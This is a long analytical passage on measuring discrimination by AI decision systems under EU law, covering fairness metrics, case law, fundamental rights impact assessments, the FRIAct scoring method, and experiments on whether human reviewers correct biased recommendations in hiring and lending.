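A caseworker who judges discrimination by precision or miss rates doesn't change the list, because those are already equal. One who wants equal selection rates clears 700 of the 1,400 foreign-born claimants, and one who wants equal false positive rates has to clear 875. A caseworker who believes in ignoring protected characteristics must not count how many claimants are foreign-born.

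The measures can also require opposite corrections. After the caseworker has cleared 700 people, the system and the caseworker together select 700 from each group. But the false positive rate is still 15.6% for foreign-born claimants, against 11.7% for native-born ones, so a colleague who cares about false positives would clear another 175. Another colleague, who cares about misses, would put the 700 back, because the miss rate for foreign-born claimants has risen from 30% to 65%. The caseworker and both colleagues could sincerely report that they had prevented discrimination.

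A skilled reviewer has better options. If the caseworker could pick out 350 of the 560 wrongly selected foreign-born claimants and clear only them, the two groups would have equal false positive rates. The miss rate would stay at 30%, because the review would clear nobody with an irregularity. Precision would then differ between the groups, as it did with the better model.

### The legal test in the EU

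A court applying EU law would start from the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, not from any of these measures. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A system that added points to a claimant's risk score for their ethnic origin would be an obvious example. Direct discrimination requires no bad intent, and the law allows it only in a few listed exceptions. The Court of Justice of the EU also treats the use of some proxies as direct discrimination if they are inseparable from the characteristic. The standard case, according to Weerts and colleagues, is pregnancy as a proxy for sex.

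In *Jyske Finans*, a lender required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, so the check was not direct discrimination on grounds of ethnicity. The foreign-born claimants would therefore have to show that the system disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin.

Protection under EU law also depends on the area of life. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains that the EU's directives forbid racial and ethnic discrimination in welfare as well as at work, and sex discrimination in social security. The directives cover discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only in employment. Article 21 of the Charter lists more characteristics, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. National law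 may protect people more widely.

A claim against an AI system is more likely to allege indirect discrimination than direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *Kalliri*, for example, a rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall excluded far more women than men. A court has to settle four matters before it can find indirect discrimination.

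The legal test needs a comparison group. Who belongs in that group depends on whom the disputed rule covers, so the Court once rejected figures for Berlin because the rule in that case applied throughout Germany. The choice of group also determines the measure of discrimination. For the investigation system, comparing all claimants would give selection rates, and comparing only those whose claims had nothing wrong would give false positive rates.

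The court must then find a particular disadvantage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor, which could give higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority found that this disadvantaged them because an employee was more likely to examine their applications by hand. The harm in that case was human review, which an agency may present as the safeguard.

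If the claimants raise a presumption of discrimination, the agency has to rebut it or justify the rule. Courts may count an organisation's refusal to supply information against it, and outside research can also help the claimants. A Dutch student complained in 2022 that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience, together with studies of face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university.

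The agency needs a legitimate aim to justify the rule. Recovering money paid in error would probably qualify, although Wachter and colleagues doubt that economic reasons are enough on their own.

Finally, the rule must be appropriate and necessary for that aim. If a less discriminatory rule would achieve the same thing, the agency must use it. The Dutch authority said the tax administration could have used such a rule by combining nationality with residence status, which was closer to what the law on eligibility required. Weerts and colleagues caution that accuracy measured against biased records is weak evidence of how well a system works, which limits its value as a defence for an agency.

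### Why the law sets no fixed number

The legal test depends partly on how large the disadvantage is. In *Seymour-Smith*, a UK rule required employees to have two years' service before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The requirement was met by 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women, and the Court did not think this showed that a considerably smaller percentage of women could meet it. In other cases, the Court found the disadvantage large enough where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, once suggested that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller gap may be enough if it has persisted for a long time. The Court sometimes needs no figures, as when a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service. The disadvantage to women was obvious because service was compulsory only for men.

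These percentages measure different things. The figures in *Seymour-Smith* are the rates at which men and women qualified, while the 80% describes the make-up of the affected group. Wachter and colleagues point out that the second approach works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the benefits example, foreign-born claimants are two-thirds of those selected. If only 300 of 3,000 claimants were foreign-born, the same selection rates would mean that 140 foreign-born and 630 native-born claimants were selected. Foreign-born claimants would then make up 18% of those selected, even though they were still twice as likely as native-born claimants to be selected. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court recommended comparing the proportions in both groups, but it has not done so consistently.

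Existing inequality can also affect how the law treats a gap between groups. In *YS v NK*, a cut to large pensions affected mainly men. The Advocate General attributed this to men's higher earnings and senior positions, and reasoned that a measure needs less justification if it does not worsen existing inequality. Weerts and colleagues interpret this as a principle that indirect discrimination law addresses measures that reinforce inequality, not every imbalance. They add that the Court has applied the principle unevenly.

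Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard it as deliberate, because legislators left judges room to weigh the kind of harm, the group affected and the national background. Engineers therefore have no fixed standard to design for.

In 1978, US agencies gave employers the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Women's qualifying rate in *Seymour-Smith* was 89% of men's, so the requirement challenged in that case would have passed.

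The US rule is a rule of thumb for hiring, where being selected benefits the person, and it works poorly for investigations. Suppose a system investigates 4% of foreign-born claimants and 2% of native-born ones. The favourable outcome is not being investigated, which happens to 96% of foreign-born claimants and 98% of native-born ones, a ratio of 0.98. The system would pass easily even though foreign-born claimants were twice as likely to be investigated.

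### A warning signal, but not a verdict

Discrimination is still worth measuring without a legal threshold. A claimant may notice signs of prejudice in an official, but someone selected by a risk score doesn't know how the system treated anyone else. Wachter and colleagues therefore want organisations to produce standard statistics as an "early warning system" to alert them to possible discrimination and give judges consistent evidence.

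They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. An analyst first compares the protected group's share of the people selected with its share of the people not selected. Foreign-born claimants make up 67% of those selected (1,400 of 2,100) and 41% of those not selected (1,600 of 3,900). The analyst then repeats the comparison within categories that may legitimately affect selection, such as the type of benefit. If the disparity shrinks, the type of benefit accounts for part of it.

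The result depends heavily on which categories the analyst picks. Comparing only claimants who have gaps in their address history might make the disparity disappear, even if the use of those gaps is what the claimants object to. An agency can therefore use the measure to work out where to look, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is acceptable.

Teodorescu and colleagues want more standardisation. They argue that the AI Act's lack of quantifiable fairness measures creates legal risks that will deter investment, and they propose a public platform on which companies report their scores, subject to audit. The gap they describe is real. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, count five mentions of fairness in the Act and no definition in its binding text. Wachter and colleagues would standardise the evidence but leave the judgment to courts and lawmakers, partly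 because organisations free to choose their own measure could pick the one that flatters them. (Who may legitimately choose it is a separate problem.)

One reason not to let a score decide the matter is that an agency can reach a target without helping anyone. It could equalise false positive rates at 31.1% by investigating another 467 native-born claimants who had done nothing wrong, and no foreign-born claimant would be better off. Weerts and colleagues note that some software for "fair" machine learning equalises by making the better-off group worse off. In cases about benefits at work, the Court has instead required employers to extend the advantage to the excluded group.

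A system can also score well and still discriminate. If an official treats one claimant worse because of her ethnicity, that is direct discrimination, whatever the averages are. A system may also treat men and women equally overall, and ethnic groups likewise, but treat women from one minority worse. The law is weak here too, since in *Parris* the Court refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of age and sexual orientation when neither ground sufficed alone.

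Correcting a score by hand also carries legal risk. Caseworkers who clear files *because* the claimants belong to a protected group are treating people differently on that ground. Weerts and colleagues compare separate decision thresholds for each group to quotas, which the Court has allowed only when they are flexible, and liken staying within the law to walking a tightrope. If an agency's figures show a worrying gap, it is usually safer to re-examine the system, and perhaps drop the address rule, than to tell reviewers to even out the numbers.

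### Missing data on protected characteristics

The agency must know who belongs to which group to calculate any of the group statistics. Many organisations know their clients' age and sex but not their ethnic origin, disability or sexual orientation. Wachter and colleagues explain that this gap is partly intentional, because European data protection law limits the collection of sensitive data, in response to its misuse during the Second World War. Claimants have even less information. In two employment cases, the Court held that an employer did not have to release other people's personal data to someone trying to prove discrimination.

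An analyst can try to use a proxy for the missing data, for instance by guessing ethnic origin from surnames or postcodes. Suppose the system selects 46.7% of an ethnic minority and 23.3% of an equally large majority, and the analyst guesses correctly for 80% of each group. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets selected, the rates will appear to be 42% and 28%, which shrinks the gap from 23 points to 14. The proxy can also exaggerate the gap. This happens if the system is more likely to select people with foreign-sounding surnames, because the minority members whom the analyst identifies correctly are then selected more often than the minority as a whole.

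Since 2026, EU law has given agencies more freedom to use the real data. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process "special categories" of personal data to detect bias. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or nationality. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI. According to its recitals, bias can also result from what deployers do, so the benefits agency can arguably check for bias in its caseworkers' overrides as well as in the system's selections.

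The permission is exceptional. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary, and an organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
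- record why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions make it harder to evaluate human review. If no other party may access the data, outside researchers may be unable to check the agency's results. An agency that deletes the data after correcting a bias would need to collect it again to find out whether its reviewers had brought the bias back.

The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should stay strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but the digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data.

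*Article 4a* gives deployers only a permission and expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it along with the rules on oversight. The agency can therefore comply with *Article 4a* without asking claimants about their ethnic origin. If it doesn't ask, it can't directly measure whether its reviewers narrow or widen the gap between ethnic groups.

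## Impact assessments, checklists and what organisations say they do

Article 27 of the AI Act will soon require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. They will have to include their plans for human review. A FRIA costs far less than an experiment, and a regulator can read it in an afternoon. But the organisation writes it before the system has affected anyone, so its description of human review is a forecast.

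### What Article 27 requires

The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, such as housing or healthcare. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. The benefits agency would need a FRIA, but a private firm that screens job applicants with AI usually would not, although the Act also treats recruitment as high-risk.

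According to the text in RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must include:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account
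- a description of how the deployer will implement human oversight
- the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

For human oversight, Article 27 requires only a description. The agency could write that a trained caseworker approves every refusal without reporting how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers catch.

The deployer then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on one by the provider, but a provider is unlikely to know how many files each caseworker has to clear in a day. The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed.

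It may also refer to the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. However, Mantelero (2026) warns in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note of ethics advice for researchers who apply for EU funding, that data protection assessments in practice pay limited attention to other rights. Rijo (2026) reports this warning in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. An agency that copies from such an assessment may describe carefully how it stores a claimant's file but hardly mention that she could lose her home.

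The official form is still a draft. The European Commission is consulting on it from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission's AI Office drafted the form with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and its questions mirror the list in Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version once the duty applies on 2 December 2027. The AI Office has invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. This trial can show whether people understand the questions, but checking whether their answers are correct would require comparing them with what later happens to claimants.

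ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, urged the Commission to require that people who perform FRIAs have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. It also wanted the benchmarks to come from human rights standards. Article 27 contains neither requirement.

### Whether a right can go on a scale

An agency that has to list "risks of harm" must first decide what counts as an effect on a right. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, contrast a rights view, in which an organisation has either respected a right or violated it, with a risk view, in which the assessor estimates how likely and how severe possible unwanted events would be. The AI Act mixes the two. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 27 requires an assessment of the "impact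 on fundamental rights".

Suppose the agency breaks the law by paying one claimant three weeks late and refusing to pay another. On a strict rights view, both are violations, and the agency has no reason to deal with the refusal first. On the risk view, the agency can rank them, but it can miss a violation that causes no measurable loss, such as a caseworker reading someone's medical records out of curiosity.

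Malgieri and Santos start from the rights view and treat interference with a right as a spectrum, from ordinary social contact to outright violation. They argue that assessors can and should measure where a case falls on it. They say the words existing methods use, such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", are vague or circular. Their framework rates severity on several parameters, covering objective and subjective effects as well as effects on individuals, groups and society. In the benefits example, an assessor might record how much money a claimant lost and for how long, how degrading she found the process, whether refusals fell mainly on one community, and whether eligible people stopped applying.

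Many human rights scholars are reluctant to quantify rights. Scoring rights implies that a small loss of one right might be worth a gain elsewhere, and the law forbids that exchange for some rights. Malgieri and Santos also cite a concern that merging risks and rights could change what both words mean. They reply that several EU laws already include duties to assess risks to rights, and that most of these duties are meaningless without criteria for measuring those risks.

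That reply seems right, though it doesn't fully answer the objection. An agency that decides which refusals to check twice is already ranking them, and publishing its scale lets others dispute the ranking. Rating how bad a violation would be also doesn't make the violation lawful. The objection is stronger against methods that turn the ratings into a pass mark.

### Scoring a loan system

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a method of this kind, called FRIAct. Before deployment, an assessor gives each affected right three ratings from 1 to 10:

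- intensity, the worst harm that the system could do to the right
- effort of remediation, the resources needed to put the harm right
- likelihood, the probability that an error by the system leads to the harm.

The tool combines them as follows:

severity = (intensity + effort) ÷ 2

impact significance = severity × likelihood.

A separate questionnaire covers the system's design, data, transparency, performance, oversight and monitoring. Its result, rescaled to run up to 100, enters the final score for each right:

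final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × impact significance.

A system that scores below 50 passes. A score from 50 up to 75 means it needs mitigation or monitoring, and at 75 or above it cannot go ahead as planned. Cosentini and colleagues acknowledge that both the 30/70 weights and the thresholds are arbitrary.

They demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a fictitious system that gives bank staff a credit score and answers their questions about loan applicants. For human dignity, they rate intensity at 10 because they regard a wrongful refusal as a severe violation. Effort is 2 and likelihood is 1, so severity and impact significance are both 6. With a questionnaire result of 31, the final score is 9.3 + 4.2 = 13.5, which passes comfortably.

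The two severity ratings are hard to reconcile. On the tool's scale, an intensity of 10 means a profound and possibly irreversible impact, whereas an effort of 2 means that putting it right is trivial. Averaging them also hides how serious the harm is. The table shows how the score for human dignity changes if the questionnaire result stays at 31 and the other ratings change.

| Intensity | Effort | Likelihood | Severity | Impact significance | Final score |
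|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13.5 (published example) |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 54 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 72.3 |

Because the method averages effort and intensity, a catastrophic harm that is easy to remedy gets the same score as a less grave harm that takes substantial effort to remedy. Some people would accept that result, but nothing in the method establishes its assumption that an extra point of effort matters as much as an extra point of intensity.

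Likelihood affects the result much more. If it is 1, impact significance cannot exceed 10, so the final score cannot exceed 37 even with the worst possible questionnaire result, and no system can fail, however grave the harm. With the published severity of 6, LoanLens would still pass if the harm to dignity were "almost certain", the tool's label for a likelihood of 9. An assessor using these thresholds could approve a system expected to violate people's dignity routinely, even though Cosentini and colleagues describe human dignity as an absolute right.

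### Where the reviewer enters the score

LoanLens gets a likelihood of 1 and an effort of 2 for every right in the matrix, and Cosentini and colleagues justify both ratings by citing strong human oversight. Bank staff make the final decision and can override the score, which is supposed to make harmful errors rare and easy to correct. Oversight also earns the best possible rating, 1, in its own section of the questionnaire, so the same assumption about reviewers lowers the score in three places.

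The example contains no evidence for that assumption. The credit-scoring model must reach an accuracy of at least 80% before deployment, and the chatbot must answer at least 90% of queries correctly, but the reviewers have no threshold to meet. Under the questionnaire, a system cannot go ahead if staff have no way to override it, but no question covers how often staff override the right cases. Staff using LoanLens must justify an override in writing, which makes disagreeing with the score more work than accepting it.

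A model with 80% accuracy misclassifies 200 of every 1,000 applicants. Suppose half of those errors are wrongful refusals, and the bank's staff catch 44% of them, the share of planted errors that experts caught in *EduPanel*. Then 56 of every 1,000 applicants would still be wrongly refused. That seems inconsistent with a likelihood score of 1, which the tool describes as a harm that would occur "only under exceptional conditions". The bank's staff might do much better than the experts in that study, who were checking ratings of teaching videos, but the bank would have to test them to find out.

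After deployment the tool adds a fourth rating, robustness, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy on a scale of 10. An accuracy of 80% gives a robustness rating of 2. The tool averages this with the likelihood of 1 to get 1.5, which raises the impact significance for human dignity from 6 to 9. The likelihood stays at 1 in the example and the added rating measures the model's performance, so the assessors learn nothing about the reviewers from the update.

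The completed matrix that MediaLaws published has nine rows, including the right to marry and the rights of the elderly. It has none for non-discrimination, privacy, data protection or an effective remedy, although the example lists foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that algorithmic bias might affect. A lender could follow the example and never score non-discrimination, which critics of credit scoring would probably raise first.

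LoanLens is a teaching example, and a real assessor could choose other rights and more cautious ratings. Unlike a prose assessment, the method lets anyone see that the likelihood is 1, ask where the number came from, and recalculate the score with another. If a bank tested its staff with planted errors, the bank could replace the assumed likelihood with an estimate based on the model's error rate and the reviewers' miss rate.

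### Ratings without a total, and the Council of Europe's method

Mantelero's note avoids some of these problems because it uses no numbers. According to Rijo, the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it, and the difficulty of putting it right. The assessor does not average across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. FRIAct also keeps the rights separate, but it combines the components of each score. The note is advice, not official EU guidance. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority has released a free desktop tool that likewise rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

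Verbal levels such as "low" avoid false precision. But an assessor who believes that caseworkers will catch the errors can just as easily write "low" as "1", and readers then have less to recalculate.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which assesses impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. Cosentini and colleagues describe it as covering risk identification, impact assessment, governance evaluation and continuous mitigation. HUDERIA is non-binding and extends to institutions, whereas a FRIA is compulsory for the deployers in Article 27 and focuses on the people a system is likely to affect.

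The difference could matter for the benefits agency. If its system produces thousands of wrongful refusals, the appeals may overwhelm the tribunals, and people with unrelated cases will wait longer for a hearing. Caseworkers could not see that harm to the rule of law in any single claimant's file, so the agency would need another safeguard. Listing more harms still does not show how many of them the reviewers prevent.

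### What organisations told the FRA

Interviews can show what organisations do before the law requires them to fill in a form. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with providers and deployers of potentially high-risk systems and with experts. The interviews covered systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in the areas of asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Researchers also spoke with 18 members of the public.

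None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments mostly covered data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. Providers and deployers mentioned few other rights. Nobody working in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

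The organisations interviewed said they relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks. They also named data protection measures, bias tests and external audits. FRA found a general lack of examples and evidence showing which measures work. It warned that human oversight cannot be the only solution and is not necessarily the most effective one, particularly where nobody knows how biased the system and its reviewers are.

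So the assumption in the LoanLens example is probably not unique to it. People who build and run such systems also expect the reviewer to deal with risks that they have not assessed systematically. If they do the same in their FRIAs, the oversight section will be most reassuring in the organisations that know least about their reviewers.

The study's 38 interviewees, some of them outside experts, are too few to show how common a practice is in the five countries, let alone in the EU. FRA chose the countries partly for variety and partly because the research was feasible there. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when the Act was new and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since. An interviewee who didn't mention a right may still have considered it at work, or a colleague may have. Some people interviewed about the same system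 disagreed on how the Act would classify it.

Some of the bias may favour the organisations, because those that agree to talk to a human rights agency are likely to take the subject more seriously than those that decline, and people tend to describe their own work favourably. That makes the absence of structured assessment more striking. The study could not have shown whether reviewers catch errors, because the researchers interviewed people about their systems and did not test the review. FRA calls for more studies and testing, and argues that self-assessment works only alongside well-resourced independent oversight.

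### Checklists and tests of oversight

A regulator that wants more than the organisation's own account can send an auditor. In their comparison of checklists with empirical tests, Langer and colleagues give examples of what the auditor might check: whether someone has made the reviewer aware of automation bias, whether the reviewer has had enough training to understand what the system can and cannot do, and whether there is a stop button.

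Checklists are quick, and they can reveal some failures without an experiment, such as a missing stop button or untrained reviewers. But an organisation can get a "yes" on all three items even if its reviewer misses every wrongful refusal. It is also hard to decide when a list is complete, since an auditor could keep adding working conditions such as the length of a shift or the reviewer's qualifications. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify it afterwards.

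The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected reasons why a good-looking arrangement can fail. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions:

- About the technology: the system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people working with machines: automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; reviewers have the authority to decide; people and machines together do better; reviewers have workable ways to override; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
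- About people: reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning that they are committed to reducing risks and consider the interests of everyone affected.

In Poland, employment advisers had formal authority to change the category that an algorithm assigned to a job seeker. But some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes, and advisers had heavy workloads and little training. An auditor whose checklist covered only the written rules would have recorded that advisers could override the algorithm.

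The EDPS gives a case in which each assumption failed, such as the Uber safety driver who was watching a television programme when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. One case is enough to show that reviewers are not always ready to act, but not how often they are unprepared. Several of the cases also involve cars and aircraft, where people have seconds to react, whereas a caseworker usually has longer. The assumptions are therefore most useful as a list of things to test. For example, an agency that assumes its system will flag claims with conflicting income records can submit a few such claims and check whether the system flags them.

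Langer and colleagues describe a fuller test, in which reviewers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps most. Unlike a checklist, this produces evidence of what reviewers can do and what effect they have, but it requires people who know how to design and interpret such studies. Results from a hiring office may not apply to a benefits office. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the system or the staff change, and reliable conclusions may take several studies.

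The staff time is also significant. If each file takes ten minutes, reviewing 100 planted files takes a caseworker almost 17 hours, not counting the time to prepare them. A national benefits agency can spare that time for a sample of its staff, but a small company might decide not to use the system because of it. Langer and colleagues already worry that uncertainty about compliance will hold back small businesses.

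Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is not clear enough. That would save money, but the wrong systems would be tested. The benefits agency with trained staff, written warnings and a stop button would get a clear result, so nobody would test whether its caseworkers catch wrongful refusals. It would make more sense to use the checklist to reject arrangements that obviously cannot work, then test the ones that pass, starting with the systems that can do the most harm.

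## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers stop discrimination

An experimenter can build a bias into a system, show its recommendations to one group of people but not another, and measure how much of the bias appears in their decisions. People are assigned to the groups at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who is in them. Two large experiments have tested discrimination this way, one with European professionals and the other with members of the US public.

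### The European hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran the European experiment in 2023. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 528 people in Italy and Germany first played job and loan applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much they would pay back if someone lent them 100 points and the loan earned them 300. The sums measured how good an employee each person would be, and the repayment decision measured how good a borrower they would be.

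The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, gender, nationality and interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models used the same data without gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

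Finally, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic the model used, such as two minus signs next to "Female". They could ignore the grades.

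For each applicant they chose, an HR professional earned 4 points per sum the applicant had got right, minus a wage of 100 points (€4.30) paid to the applicant. A banker earned whatever a chosen borrower repaid. The choices therefore had small but real consequences for both sides.

### How the researchers estimated discrimination

The researchers estimated how each difference between two applicants changed the choice. In simplified form:

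probability of choosing applicant 1 = 0.5 + *a* × woman + *b* × Italian + effects of education, age, income and interview score.

"Woman" equals 1 if only the first applicant is a woman, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they are the same sex. "Italian" works the same way. If participants ignored gender, *a* would be zero. A positive *a* means that women had an advantage over men with the same other characteristics.

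Among participants without an AI, *a* was 0.042 in a version of the equation that also accounts for how similar each applicant was to the participant. These participants chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. The same estimates imply that German participants chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italian participants about 51%.

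All the characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' choices, and the people they picked without an AI performed no better than people picked at random would have.

### What the two systems changed

Participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the fair one.

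Reviewers lost money by ignoring the AI's advice. In the generic group, the employees they hired solved 59.9 sums on average, while those the AI recommended solved 64.8. The borrowers they chose repaid 109.8 points, compared with 119.8 for those the AI recommended.

The generic AI still moved choices towards men and Germans, and so against women and Italians. The two accounts of the experiment differ on how far women lost out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the full report found a weaker effect. The preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male participants. The analysis also found that the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence, while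 its nationality grades clearly pushed choices towards Germans. The evidence that women ended up worse off than men is therefore less solid than the evidence that Italians ended up worse off than Germans.

The gender gap, which had favoured women, disappeared with the fair AI. The nationality bias remained, and German participants still preferred Germans even though the system gave them no reason to.

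### Ignoring advice and absorbing its bias

In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This seems odd at first, since people who distrust a system should be safe from its prejudices. But a little influence can be enough. Suppose a participant left alone would choose the woman in 54% of mixed pairs, and the AI would choose her in 10% (an invented figure). The participant lets the AI decide one pair in five and ignores it in the rest. The woman's chance is then

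0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 10% = 45.2%.

This participant has ignored 80% of the advice and lost most of its help in finding good workers, yet women have still gone from a small advantage to a small disadvantage. To avoid the bias, the participant would have to ignore the gender grade and use the others.

Earlier research suggests that people may be selective about which advice they ignore. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites Green and Chen (2021) among those who found that algorithmic outputs can change how people weigh evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied "selective adherence" in public agencies, the habit of following an algorithm's advice when it fits what one already believes. A caseworker with this habit would accept a wrongful refusal of a claimant from a group she distrusts, but question the same refusal for someone else.

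The JRC experiment offers mixed support for this idea. The conference paper concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and the system that favoured men influenced male participants more than female ones. For nationality, the full report contradicts itself about whether Germans or Italians shifted more. The researchers had asked all participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences affected choices about as much in the generic group as among people without an AI, but they should have had more effect in the generic group if participants mainly followed advice they agreed with.

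An accurate, unprejudiced AI could in theory help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a female applicant would produce work worth 7 and a male applicant work worth 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 better. An employer who has to guess might rate them at 8 and 5 and hire the woman, but one who sees accurate predictions of 7 and 6 would hire the man. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, since participants' preferences had about as much influence with the fair AI as without any AI. But participants hardly used the predictions, so this was a weak test of the theory.

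### Whose interests participants served

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German interviewee asked whose perspective to take, the candidate's or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

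Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. But the conflict they described was present in the experiment, because the discriminatory AI was more profitable to follow. In banking, the borrowers it recommended repaid 119.8 points, against 114.9 for those the fair AI recommended. (The researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overestimated how well both work.) An employer who tells reviewers only to choose the best performers may be giving them a reason to leave such a bias in place.

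Participants' own accounts were a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had told them what each did. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than others did. An agency will therefore learn little about how its caseworkers use a system by surveying them.

### What the design leaves open

In some ways, the participants' job was easier than a real reviewer's. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, then checked with a question that they had understood. Caseworkers rarely get such a clear warning about a product their agency has paid for. If people absorb a bias despite being warned about it, they would probably do no better without the warning.

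In the experiment, "fair" meant only that the system was not given gender or nationality. The researchers first tried to balance the results by giving some training examples more weight than others, but they could not get satisfactory fairness scores for both attributes at once, so they removed them. Income and education remained, and either could act as a proxy. We can therefore learn little from the results about a system whose recommendations meet one of the group fairness measures.

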